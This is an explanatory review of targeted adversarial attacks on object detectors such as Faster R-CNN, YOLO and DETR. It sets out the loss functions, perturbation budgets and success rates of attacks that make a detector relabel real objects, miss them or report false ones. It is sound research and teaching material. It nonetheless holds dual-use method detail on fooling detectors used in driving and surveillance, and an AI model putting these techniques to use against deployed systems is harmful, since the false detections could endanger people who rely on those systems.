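# Targeted adversarial attacks on object detectors: relabelling real objects and fabricating false ones

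## How detectors produce boxes and labels, and what an attacker can change

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a rectangle around it (the bounding box) and a label from a fixed set of classes, such as "person" or "stop sign". Current detectors are neural networks that learn from photographs in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes by hand. They are used in driving, robotics and surveillance. An adversarial attack alters the input image, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network's output is wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong output in advance. The attacker can make the detector give a real object a different label or report an object where there is none. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of relabelling in which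 the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella.

Most detectors score thousands of candidate boxes per image and then discard nearly all of them, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per image. Both forms of attack try to change the scores of these candidate boxes.

### Three routes from pixels to boxes

Faster R-CNN, which Ren, He and colleagues introduced in 2015, processes an image in two stages. A 1000 by 600 pixel photograph of a dog on a pavement first passes through a backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that turns pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. The backbone outputs a coarse map of about 60 by 40 positions, one for every 16 pixels in each direction. Attacks such as TFA (Targeted Feature space Attack) target internal values like these.

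A small network, the region proposal network, then slides over the map. At each position it scores nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. That makes roughly 20,000 anchors for the whole photograph. For each anchor it outputs four corrections to the box and an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any known class rather than background. The score at one position depends on a wide patch of the image (228 pixels across, with the larger of the two backbones Ren and colleagues tried), so changing the pavement beside the dog can also change the dog's score.

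About 2,000 proposals remain after near-duplicates are removed, and in the usual setting the 300 with the highest objectness go on to the second stage. There, a classifier from an earlier system, *Fast R-CNN* (2015), uses the features inside each proposal to compute a score for every class and for background, and adjusts the box again. The detector assigns the label "dog" only at this stage. An attacker who wants the detector to report a cat on the bare pavement therefore has to get a proposal there into the top 300 and then make the classifier label it "cat".

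YOLO has no proposal stage. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and had each cell predict two boxes, 98 in total, in a single pass through one network. Each box had a confidence, trained towards zero if the cell contained no object and otherwise towards the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Each cell also predicted class probabilities that assumed an object was present, such as the probability that the object was a dog. Multiplying that probability by a box's confidence gives the box's score for "dog".

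*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) kept this split between whether an object is present and what it is. The detector predicts three boxes per cell on each of three grids of different resolutions. Each box has its own four coordinates, objectness score and 80 class scores, one for each class in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The number of candidate boxes grows with image size, reaching 120,960 at 1024 by 1920 pixels, according to *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019).

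YOLOv3 scores each class independently, so that a box can count as both "woman" and "person". Raising the "cat" score therefore does not in itself lower the "dog" score. Training corrects class scores only in boxes matched to a real object. For a box over bare pavement, it only lowers the objectness and leaves the class scores at whatever values the network produces. An attack that raises only the objectness of such boxes may well create objects, but the attacker cannot choose their classes.

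DETR, a more recent design introduced by Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, uses no anchors or grids. It also starts with a backbone that produces a feature map. A transformer, a network built around self-attention (the operation by which each position draws information from the others), then predicts one box and one label for each of 100 slots, known as object queries. The label can be "no object", which serves the same purpose as a low objectness score. Most slots get this label because a typical photograph contains far fewer than 100 objects. During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot, and the loss pushes the remaining slots towards "no object". DETR has no separate objectness score for an attacker to raise, so adding a false cat means changing a slot's label from "no object" to "cat".

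### From candidates to a result

Faster R-CNN and YOLO first discard candidate boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which presents the Targeted Objectness Gradient attacks, gives this confidence for YOLOv3 as the largest value of C · p(c) over all classes c, where C is the box's objectness and p(c) is its score for class c. If the box around the dog has an objectness of 0.9 and a dog score of 0.8, the product is 0.72, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the objectness to 0.5, the product drops to 0.40 and the detector discards the box, although its dog score has not changed. If the attack instead raises the cat score to 0.95 and leaves the objectness alone, the box stays and its label becomes "cat".

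Many of the surviving boxes surround the same dog, each shifted by a few pixels. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for separate ones. NMS takes the highest-scoring box M, deletes every other box b for which IoU(M, b) ≥ N, where N is a fixed threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Ren and colleagues set N to 0.7 for their region proposals. If an attacker removes the dog label from only the highest-scoring box, NMS may keep a neighbour that still has the label, so a successful attack has to change the whole cluster.

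DETR does not need NMS. Carion and colleagues checked this by adding NMS after each layer of their decoder, the part of the transformer that fills the slots. It helped after the first layer, where duplicates still occurred, but slightly hurt accuracy after the last layers, where it deleted correct boxes. Some YOLO models have since dropped NMS too. YOLOv10 did so in 2024, but YOLO11 to YOLO13 kept it for compatibility with existing software, according to *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026). YOLO26 dropped it again. Its developers, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, say in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS.

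Researchers grade detectors by mean average precision (mAP). For each class, they rank all reported boxes by confidence and go down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). A box is correct if its IoU with a real object of that class reaches a threshold, traditionally 0.5. Average precision is the mean of the precision at evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. The threshold greatly affects the score. YOLOv3 scores 57.9 at an IoU of 0.5 but 33.0 under COCO's rule, which averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes averaging over thresholds in its definition of mAP, whereas Chow and colleagues define mAP as the plain mean over classes, so figures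 from different papers may not be comparable.

mAP is a poor measure of targeted attacks because any kind of error lowers it, so nobody can tell from the score which attack took place. In the TOG report, one YOLOv3 detector's mAP drops from 83.43 to 0.31 when the attack makes objects vanish, to 1.41 when it fills the image with false ones, and to 4.58 or 1.73 when it changes objects' labels, depending on which wrong label the attacker picks.

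Conversely, a fully successful attack may barely lower mAP. An attack that adds one confident false cat to every test image and disturbs nothing else reduces only the average precision for "cat". mAP can therefore fall by at most 5 points on PASCAL VOC, the other standard collection, which has 20 classes, and by at most 1.25 points on COCO, which has 80. Redmon and Farhadi make a related objection, that mAP depends only on the order of the boxes within each class. A false cat that ranks below all the true ones does not lower mAP.

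### The perturbation, its budget and the gradient step

An attacker who works on the digital image adds a perturbation δ to the original x and submits x′ = x + δ. To keep δ inconspicuous, attackers usually limit its L∞ norm, the largest change to any colour value of any pixel, to a perturbation budget ε. On the ordinary scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 allows a value of 120 to end anywhere between 112 and 128. Some papers use a scale from 0 to 1. The ε of 0.031 in the TOG report makes sense only on that scale, where it corresponds to about 8 out of 255. Other norms measure the Euclidean length of δ (L2) or the number of pixels it changes (L0), and a perturbation can be small by one norm and large by another. TOG, for example, changes no colour value by more than ε but alters nearly every pixel.

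To find δ, the attacker turns training around. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures the distance between the actual output and the right one. The attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image, and its loss measures the distance to the output that the attacker wants. Chow and colleagues use this update:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π [ x′ₜ − α · sign( ∇L(x′ₜ, O*) ) ]

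O* is the list of detections the attacker wants, for instance the original list with "cat" in place of "dog". For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of this rate, so every value moves by the same small step α. The operator Π then clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε to the edge of the permitted range. The attack starts from the unaltered image and repeats the step until the detector gives the wanted output or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

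The TOG report uses a step of 0.008, about 2 on the 255 scale, and ten rounds. A pixel value of 120 whose gradient stays positive would go to 118, 116, 114 and 112, and then stay there because it has reached the budget of 8. For an untargeted attack, where any error counts as success, the minus sign becomes a plus and O* becomes the list of correct detections, so each step pushes the detector's output away from them.

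Such small steps can have large effects because each one changes so many pixel values. To a first approximation, one step lowers the loss by α times the sum of the absolute gradients. For a colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, that sum has 519,168 terms, and none of them cancel out.

Computing the gradient requires the detector's weights. An attacker has white-box access if they can compute gradients through the detector under attack, and black-box access if they cannot. Nguyen and colleagues add a gray-box level for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. In their scheme, a black-box attacker can also submit images and see the boxes and scores the detector returns. An attacker without gradients often computes a perturbation on a surrogate, a different detector whose weights they have, and hopes that it will also work on the detector under attack.

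### Three effects, with or without a chosen label

A vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects in the image, typically by lowering objectness. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place and changes its label to one the attacker chose. A fabrication attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. In an untargeted attack, any of these errors counts as success, and the type of error can vary with the image. When Chow and colleagues ran the untargeted version of TOG against Faster R-CNN on four sample pictures, the detector reported false objects in three and no objects in the fourth, which showed two cats.

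For the photograph of the dog, the combinations look like this:

| Effect | Label left open | Label fixed by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | The dog is missing from the output | No label to fix |
| Changed label | The dog comes out as anything except a dog | The dog comes out as a cat (mislabelling attack) |
| Fabrication | False boxes appear, whatever their labels | A cat appears on the bare pavement (chosen-label fabrication) |

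Authors disagree about which of these effects count as "targeted". Nguyen and colleagues require the attacker to specify the label, and they include vanishing by treating "background" as a label. Chow and colleagues call any of the three effects targeted if the attacker chose it, so an attack that produces many arbitrary boxes can qualify.

The success rates reflect this difference. For fabrication, Chow and colleagues count the share of test images in which the detector reports more objects after the attack than before. An image counts the same whether it gains one false chair or fifty, and the rate could reach 100 per cent without a false cat in any image. Their measure for mislabelling is stricter, because an object counts only if a box that overlaps it sufficiently now has the target label. However, the old label need not disappear, so a detector that reported both a dog and a cat in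 the same place would still add to the score.

Flooding an image with false boxes also seems much easier than inserting one cat. To flood it, the attacker only has to push some of the many thousands of candidates over the threshold, at any location and with any label. To insert a single cat, the attacker must raise both the objectness and the cat score of candidates in one place, without pushing any others over the threshold or changing the dog's label. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that fabricate boxes to overload NMS and slow the detector down, a goal for which the labels are irrelevant.

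### Four scopes of success

How much a successful attack proves depends on the conditions in which the perturbation had to work. In the simplest case, the attacker computes a perturbation for one photograph using one detector, then tests it on that same photograph and detector. Success shows that the detector has a weakness near that image. The attacker must either know the exact image beforehand or have time to run the optimisation once it arrives.

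A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker optimises over a collection of images. Success on that collection shows that one pattern can work on many scenes, but an unseen-image test, which uses new images and the same detector, is needed to show whether it works beyond them. In cross-model transfer, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate and applies it to a detector with other weights and perhaps another architecture. Both image-specific and universal perturbations can be tested this way. The hardest test applies a universal perturbation to new images and an unfamiliar detector.

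The field's terms blur these distinctions. The TOG report includes a universal perturbation for making objects vanish, which Chow and colleagues optimised on 12,800 training images using gradients from the victim detector, then tested on separate images. This tests unseen images with white-box access, but they call it a black-box attack "by adversarial transferability" because the attacker only adds a finished pattern to each new image. In their other 2020 paper, the same group use "transferability" mainly for success against a different detector, but they also use "cross-resolution transferability" for success against the same detector when only the input image size changes.

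"Generalization" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a perturbation that works on new images or new detectors, or to a method that suits several architectures. TOG is general in the last sense. It uses no component specific to one design, so Chow and colleagues could run it against YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and SSD (a single-pass detector like YOLOv3). For the white-box results, however, they computed new perturbations on each detector.

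## Attacks computed from the detector's outputs

The most direct targeted attacks compute their loss from the detector's boxes and scores, and some reuse the detector's training loss. These attacks differ in which candidate boxes they include in the loss and when they stop. Both choices affect whether the false label appears in the detector's output.

### Relabelling region proposals

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, presented an early attack on Faster R-CNN called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It treats every region proposal as a small classification problem of its own. For each image, DAG randomly reshuffles the classes so that none keeps its place. In one photograph, all dogs might have to become cats and all cats buses. The loss is

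L = Σₙ [ f(lₙ) − f(l′ₙ) ]

The sum runs over the proposals, lₙ is the correct class of proposal n, and l′ₙ is the false one. The function f gives the network's raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability. Reducing L lowers the dog score and raises the cat score in every proposal around the dog.

In each round, DAG scales the gradient so that the most affected pixel value moves by 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, then adds the result to the image. It limits the number of rounds to 150 but sets no perturbation budget. Xie and colleagues needed 41 or 47 rounds on average, depending on the backbone, so in a typical run no pixel value could move by more than about 24.

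Perturbing an image also changes which boxes the region proposal network returns, and the classifier may still label the new boxes correctly. To counter this, Xie and colleagues raised the NMS threshold for proposals from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the perturbation. NMS then deleted fewer near-duplicates and left about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300, so most places where a new proposal might appear were within a few pixels of one the attack had already covered. The loss included only proposals that overlapped a real object (IoU above 0.1) and had a confidence above 0.1 for its class, so DAG has no term that could create an object in an empty part of the image.

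On the PASCAL VOC test images, DAG cut the mAP of one Faster R-CNN from 69.14 to 5.92. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, the mAP was 68.68, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise rather than its amount.

These figures do not measure whether the detector labelled the dogs as cats, and DAG's stopping rule gives some reason to doubt that it did. After each round, DAG drops every proposal whose highest-scoring class is no longer the correct one. Suppose a proposal starts with raw scores of 6 for dog, 5 for sheep and 2 for cat, and a few rounds later has 4.5 for dog, 5 for sheep and 3.5 for cat. The loss has fallen from 4 to 1 and the label is now "sheep", so DAG drops the proposal even though the assigned label was "cat".

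Later authors therefore disagree about whether DAG is targeted. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduces TFA, calls DAG the first targeted attack on detectors because it assigns each proposal a specific false label. Chow and colleagues call it an untargeted random attack. Their description fits better if "targeted" means that the detector has to output the chosen label, since DAG uses that label only to find a direction for the pixel changes.

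### Relabelling one kind of object

DAG relabels every object in the image at once. *Pick-Object-Attack* (Mohamad Nezami, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) aims to change the label of only one kind of object. In the paper's opening example, a sign becomes "flowers" while the labels around it stay the same. The attack was tested on a Faster R-CNN trained on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with 1,600 object classes, compared with 80 in COCO.

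The attack first finds all boxes labelled "sign" and builds a mask that is 1 inside those boxes and 0 everywhere else. It then computes the gradient of

L = − Σₐ log g(a, k)

where a runs over the boxes labelled "sign", k is the chosen class and g(a, k) is the probability that the detector gives class k in box a. If two boxes give "flowers" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.2, the loss is 4.6 + 1.6 = 6.2. If both probabilities rise to 0.9, it falls to 0.2. The attack multiplies the gradient by the mask before changing the image, so every pixel outside the sign boxes keeps its original value.

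The mask does not fully protect the other objects. A person standing in front of the sign shares pixels with it, and a detector's features at one position depend on a wide surrounding area. The loss also has no term for the person, so the optimisation does not correct a change to that label. Mohamad Nezami and colleagues checked for such damage by computing mAP for the objects outside the mask, with the detector's original output as the reference.

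Pick-Object-Attack continues after the old label has gone, whereas DAG stops there. If no box is labelled "sign" or "flowers" at that point, it takes the boxes that overlap the mask, selects the one with the highest probability for "flowers", and keeps raising that probability. An attempt counts as a success only if the output has at least one box labelled "flowers" and none labelled "sign". This is stricter than Chow and colleagues' mislabelling measure, under which the old label may remain next to the new one.

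Mohamad Nezami and colleagues report success rates above 75 per cent when they specified the new label and above 95 per cent when any wrong label counted. They targeted either the object detected with the highest confidence or the most frequent object in each image, because they considered these the hardest to change. When they fed the detector's features to an image-captioning system, the captions changed much less often than under a DAG-style attack on all objects, which makes the attack harder to notice from a system's later outputs.

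### The terms of TOG's loss

DAG needs region proposals, so it cannot attack a single-pass detector such as YOLOv3. TOG uses the training loss itself, which every neural detector has. Chow and colleagues write it out for YOLOv3 as a weighted sum of four terms:

L = L_obj + λ₁ L_noobj + λ₂ L_loc + L_prob

The terms depend on a marker mᵢ for each candidate box i. The marker is 1 if the box is responsible for an object on the list of desired detections and 0 if it is not. With Cᵢ for the objectness of the box, the first two terms are

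L_obj = Σᵢ mᵢ · ( −log Cᵢ )

L_noobj = Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) · ( −log(1 − Cᵢ) )

L_obj is small when the boxes responsible for listed objects have objectness near 1, and L_noobj is small when all other boxes have objectness near 0. The location term L_loc sums the squared errors in the responsible boxes' centre coordinates and in the square roots of their widths and heights. The square roots make a ten-pixel error in width or height count for more in a small box than in a large one.

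The class term L_prob also covers only the responsible boxes. For each class, it adds −log p if the list gives the object that class and −log(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the box's score for the class. If the list has "cat" for a box that now scores 0.02 for cat and 0.8 for dog, cat adds 3.9 and dog adds 1.6. Reducing the term therefore raises the cat score and lowers the dog score.

The attacker controls all of this by editing the list. Adding or deleting an entry switches a candidate box's marker, which determines the terms that apply to that box.

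### Desired outputs for vanishing, mislabelling and fabrication

For a vanishing attack, the attacker leaves the list empty, so every marker becomes 0 and only L_noobj remains. A box around the dog with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.3 to this loss, while an empty box at 0.01 adds 0.01. Reducing the loss therefore mainly means lowering the objectness of boxes that the detector would otherwise report.

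For a mislabelling attack, the attacker copies the detector's original output and replaces one or more of the labels. The objectness and location terms of the loss keep the boxes where they are, while the class term changes the labels. When Chow and colleagues relabel the stop sign as an umbrella, the person and the car in the two test pictures keep their labels because their entries in the copied output are unchanged. If the perturbation alters the detector's output for the person, the loss rises and the next step counteracts the change. Pick-Object-Attack has no such correction, but it leaves the pixels outside its mask untouched, whereas TOG may alter the whole image.

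Chow and colleagues choose the false labels by rule. The most-likely version takes the class with the second-highest score, which for a dog might be "cat", and the least-likely version takes the class with the lowest score, perhaps "aeroplane". The least-likely version produced the lower mAP on all five combinations of detector and dataset tested. On COCO, YOLOv3 fell from 54.89 to 7.02 with the most-likely labels and to 0.90 with the least-likely ones. This does not mean that least-likely labels are easier to obtain, because mAP falls whenever the detector fails to label the dog correctly, even if it doesn't label it an aeroplane.

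For fabrication, Chow and colleagues keep the detector's original output as the list and reverse the sign of the loss, so that each step increases it. For an empty candidate box, the term −log(1 − C) increases as the objectness C rises. At an input size of 416 by 416 pixels, YOLOv3 has 10,647 candidates, nearly all of them empty. The objectness of many of these rises at once, and the detector reports a large number of false boxes.

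The gradient of this term with respect to the raw number from which YOLOv3 computes the objectness C is C itself. A box with an objectness of 0.2 therefore has a gradient twenty times that of a box at 0.01, and the gradient grows as the objectness rises. As a result, the attack most strongly amplifies the empty regions that already had the highest objectness. Since the class term skips empty boxes, the attacker controls neither where the false objects appear nor which classes the detector assigns them.

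Increasing the full loss also lowers the real dog's objectness, shifts its box and pushes its label away from "dog", none of which a fabrication attack needs. The rule differs from the one for an untargeted attack only in whether the reference is the detector's own output or the true objects. In their other 2020 paper, Chow and colleagues replaced it with a rule that uses only the objectness loss, computed against an empty list. Vanishing reduces this loss and fabrication increases it. The new fabrication rule no longer suppresses the detection of the dog, but it still doesn't control which labels the false objects receive.

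### The scores needed to rename a bird and to add a cat

Fabricating an object with a chosen label requires larger changes to the detector's scores than mislabelling a real object does. Suppose, for example, that a detector reports a box if its objectness multiplied by its highest class score is at least 0.5.

| Candidate box | Objectness | Cat score | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around a bird, before the attack | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | Reported as "bird" |
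| Around a bird, cat score raised | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.54 | "Cat" only if the bird score is below 0.60 |
| Over empty ground, before the attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | Not reported |
| Over empty ground, only the cat score raised | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | Not reported |
| Over empty ground, both raised | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | Not reported |
| Over empty ground, both raised further | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | Reported as "cat" |

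With an objectness of 0.9, the bird's box needs a cat score above 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, to pass the threshold as a cat. The cat score must also be higher than the bird score. If the bird score is still 0.8, a cat score of 0.6 passes the threshold, but the label stays "bird". The attacker must then raise the cat score above 0.8 or lower the bird score, and the class term in TOG's loss does both.

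Over empty ground, raising the cat score alone is not enough, because the product cannot exceed the objectness of 0.01. For the product to reach 0.5, both scores must be at least 0.5, and if they are equal, each must be about 0.71. YOLOv3 computes each score by applying the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to a raw number z. To lift the objectness from 0.01 to 0.8, the perturbation must raise its raw number by 6.0, from −4.6 to 1.4. To lift the cat score from 0.02 to 0.7, it must raise that score's raw number by 4.7. An attacker who relabels the bird can skip the first change because the objectness there is already high.

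However, fabrication is easier in one respect, because the attacker needs only one candidate box over empty ground to pass the threshold as a cat. Relabelling the bird requires changing a whole cluster of overlapping boxes.

### Raising objectness and class together

Zhang and colleagues modified TOG to compare TFA, which works on internal features, with an attack on the outputs that has the same goal. TOG's mislabelling version can only rename objects already detected, and its fabrication version does not control the label. The modified attack raises the objectness and the score of the chosen class at the same time, with a perturbation budget of 16 and 80 rounds per image.

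On COCO, with 1,000 images and eight target classes, this modified TOG succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts against Faster R-CNN and 0.2 per cent (14 of 8,000) against YOLOv5, a later single-pass detector. The success rate against YOLOv5 was also 0.2 per cent on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes.

Zhang and colleagues blame the detector's layout. YOLOv5 computes objectness and class scores in one output layer, whereas Faster R-CNN computes them in separate layers. They argue that in a shared layer, the pixel changes that raise one score may oppose those that raise the other, preventing the optimisation from converging. They did not test this directly. A simple test would be to compute the gradients of the two scores separately on both detectors and check whether they point in opposite directions only on YOLOv5.

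Part of the explanation seems right. With the same budget and number of rounds, TFA succeeded against YOLOv5 in 99.8 per cent of attempts, so suitable perturbations existed for nearly every image. Modified TOG failed to find them, which suggests a problem with its optimisation rather than a robust detector.

The shared output layer is a less convincing cause. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report a second comparison, using a modified version of the attack from *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022). The original attack builds on TOG's loss and also changes other objects in the scene to make the false label more plausible. Zhang and colleagues adapted it in the same way as TOG, so it too raises objectness and class scores in the final output. It succeeded in 26.9 per cent of attempts against YOLOv5 on COCO. If a shared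 output layer were enough to defeat such attacks, this attack's success rate should also have stayed near zero.

The modified context-aware attack did slightly better on YOLOv5 than on Faster R-CNN, where its success rate was 21.6 per cent. On BDD100K it did worse on YOLOv5 (24.4 per cent) than on Faster R-CNN (69.4 per cent). A shared layer may therefore make output attacks harder in some settings, but it cannot explain a success rate of 0.2 per cent.

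Cai and colleagues tested their own version on YOLOv3, which also computes both kinds of score in one layer. At a budget of 10 on PASCAL VOC, their plain TOG baseline relabelled the chosen object in 53.8 per cent of attempts against YOLOv3 and 40.0 per cent against Faster R-CNN. This shows that a TOG-style loss can produce a chosen label on a detector of this design, but it is only indirect evidence because relabelling does not require a large rise in objectness.

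There is also a theoretical difficulty. For one box, the objectness loss and the loss for the chosen class add up to −log C − log p = −log(C · p), so reducing their sum with equal weights is the same as raising the box's final score for "cat". The two goals therefore agree at the output, and any conflict must arise in the features from which the detector computes both scores. Faster R-CNN also has shared features, because its proposal network and classifier use the same backbone.

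The detectors also use objectness differently, which could matter more. On Faster R-CNN, a false cat needs only enough objectness to get its proposal into the second stage, where the classifier supplies the final score. YOLOv5 multiplies objectness into the final score, so the attacker has to raise it much further, as the calculation with the empty ground showed. This would make YOLOv5 harder to attack through its outputs even if the two gradients never conflicted.

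Neither account explains why one modified output attack succeeded more than a hundred times as often as another on the same detector and images. The cause may be how Zhang and colleagues adapted TOG. They describe the change in words but do not specify which candidate boxes' scores the new loss raises or how it weights the two scores. An attack that tries to raise the scores of thousands of boxes at once would spread the same small budget far more thinly than an attack on one box. The 0.2 per cent result is therefore weak evidence about output attacks in general, and its gap from TFA's 99.8 per cent probably overstates the advantage of working on internal features.

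### Earlier fabrication with chosen labels

Zhang and colleagues say that all earlier targeted attacks mislabelled an object the detector had found. They overlook TOG's fabrication version, which Chow and colleagues count as targeted even though it does not give the false objects chosen labels. The context-aware attack is a stronger counterexample, but Zhang and colleagues cite it and classify it as mislabelling.

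Cai and colleagues aimed to relabel a real object, but their attack also inserts objects that are not there. In one example, the goal is to turn a bird into a table. Tables often appear with chairs in the photographs used to collect the attack's statistics, so the attack relabels a second bird as a chair and may add a "phantom" chair in an empty part of the image. It chooses labels based on how often classes occur together, and a phantom's position and size based on the average distances and sizes in the same photographs. It then adds each phantom to the list of desired detections, with a label, location and confidence, and reduces TOG's loss against that list.

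This is chosen-label fabrication, and it requires no new term in TOG's loss. The entry for the phantom object sets the marker of a candidate box over empty ground to 1. L_obj then raises the box's objectness, L_loc adjusts its position, and L_prob raises its score for "chair".

Cai and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if a box with the target label overlapped the original object with an IoU above 0.3. They did not measure how often the phantoms appeared. In the bird example, the attack succeeds if the detector reports a table in the bird's place, whether or not it also reports the phantom chair. Their success rates therefore cannot be compared with those for TFA, whose only purpose is to create false objects.

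Even earlier, in 2018, researchers described physical "creation" attacks, in which a printed pattern makes a detector report an object that is not there. The claim by Zhang and colleagues holds only in the narrower sense that they made a false object with a chosen label the main goal of a digital attack and measured how often it appeared.

Relabelling an existing object remained a common way to produce a chosen label even when the attacker did not care which object carried it. *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers requests of the form "show me the category X", which specify a label but no object. Its method uses training photographs to learn where objects of that category usually appear and how large they are, then relabels the existing box that fits best. Bao and colleagues chose not to search the whole image for a location because this could put a large box on an area without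 objects and make the scene look implausible. The method therefore cannot fulfil such a request in an image where the detector finds nothing.

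## Attacks computed from the detector's internal features

To fabricate a cat through the detector's outputs, an attacker has to select candidate boxes and raise several of their scores together. A feature-space attack avoids this by changing the values of an inner layer, and it doesn't need a detected object to start from. The detector computes a box's position, objectness and class scores from the features at that location. If the features over bare pavement come to resemble those of a real cat, all of these scores should change as they would for a real cat.

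Output attacks may also leave the inner layers largely unchanged. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) reports that when attacks made image classifiers very confident of a wrong label, the deep features of the attacked images still held the high-level content of the originals. If the same is true of detectors, an output attack that tries to add a false cat to a picture of pavement has to produce that detection from features that still represent pavement.

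### Imitating a second image

The idea of copying another picture's features comes from work on classifiers. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and a guide image g and looked for the altered image x′ that solves

minimise ‖ φ(x′) − φ(g) ‖²  subject to  ‖ x′ − x ‖∞ < 10

Here φ stands for the values at one inner layer, and the limit of 10 is on the 0 to 255 scale. Although the loss contains no label, in a test with 100 random pairs of images the classifier never gave the altered image the source's label and gave it the guide's label in 95 per cent of cases. On several other classifiers, that figure was 97 to 100 per cent.

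For the test with 100 pairs, Sabour and colleagues used a layer close to the output, where every value depends on the whole picture and has no particular location. Such a layer is enough for attacking a classifier, which gives one label per image. A false object in a detector's output also needs a location, so the attacker has to work on a layer that still has a grid of positions. Sabour and colleagues attacked such layers too, but needed larger pixel changes for those near the input. When they reconstructed pictures from the altered images' features, those from early layers looked like the source and those from later layers looked like the guide, with the change usually beginning at the layer under attack.

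*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a method that uses the same kind of squared distance to move an image's features at any layer towards any chosen values, which do not have to come from a particular picture.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow optimiser of Sabour and colleagues with small steps along the sign of the gradient, much like those in TOG. They noted that, because the loss does not include the label, the attack assumes that small pixel changes can move the features far enough into the target class's region and that the features then determine the label. To fool a second network as well, the attacker must assume that both networks learned similar features and arranged the classes in similar directions.

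These assumptions held well on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When perturbations were computed on one classifier, DenseNet-121, and tested on another, ResNet-50, their attack produced the chosen label about 33 percentage points more often than a strong output attack. The advantage disappeared on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so attacking features does not guarantee better transfer. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, tested the same pair of architectures on ImageNet and measured success rates of 1.78 per cent for the feature attack and 2.44 per cent for an output attack.

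### A feature loss for detectors

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, brought a feature loss to detectors in a method called Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA). They trained a second network, the generator, to turn a clean image into an attacked one in a single pass. This took 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 seconds for DAG, the attack that relabels region proposals round by round. The generator's training loss includes DAG's class loss and this feature loss:

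L_fea = Σₘ ‖ Aₘ ∘ (Xₘ − Rₘ) ‖

Xₘ holds the image's features at layer m of the backbone, and Rₘ is a set of random values that Wei and colleagues fixed before training. The symbol ∘ means that each difference between the two is multiplied by its own weight from Aₘ. Reducing the loss pushes the features toward the random values, most strongly where the weights are large.

The weights come from Faster R-CNN's region proposals. For each pixel, Wei and colleagues added up the scores of all proposals that cover it and divided by 300, the total number of proposals. If 60 proposals with an average score of 0.8 cover a pixel on the dog, its weight is 48/300, or 0.16. A pixel of bare pavement under three proposals with an average score of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.001. The attack therefore mainly disrupts the features of real objects and puts little weight on the background.

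On PASCAL VOC, UEA and DAG both reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 70 to 5. On SSD300, a single-pass detector that neither attack had used to compute its perturbations, UEA reduced mAP from 68 to 20, while DAG reduced it only to 64. However, both detectors had VGG16 backbones, and this shared design favours an attack on backbone features. Wei and colleagues also tested the class loss alone and the two losses together, but not the feature loss alone, so their experiment does not show whether the feature loss would be enough by itself.

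UEA is untargeted, but Wei and colleagues mention that other feature maps could replace the random values in Rₘ. Using the features of a cat picture would give the loss a specific target. The loss still would not suit fabrication, because its weights depend on proposals in the attacked image and are close to zero over an empty area, such as the bare pavement where an attacker wants a false cat to appear.

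### Weights from gradients

An attacker can instead get weights by measuring how much each feature contributes to a class score. A feature map has many channels, each a grid of numbers that responds to one kind of pattern. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a method for showing which parts of a picture led a classifier to its answer, gives each channel one weight. The weight is the gradient of the class score with respect to the channel's values, averaged over all positions. A channel has a positive weight for "cat" if higher values in it tend to raise the "cat" score.

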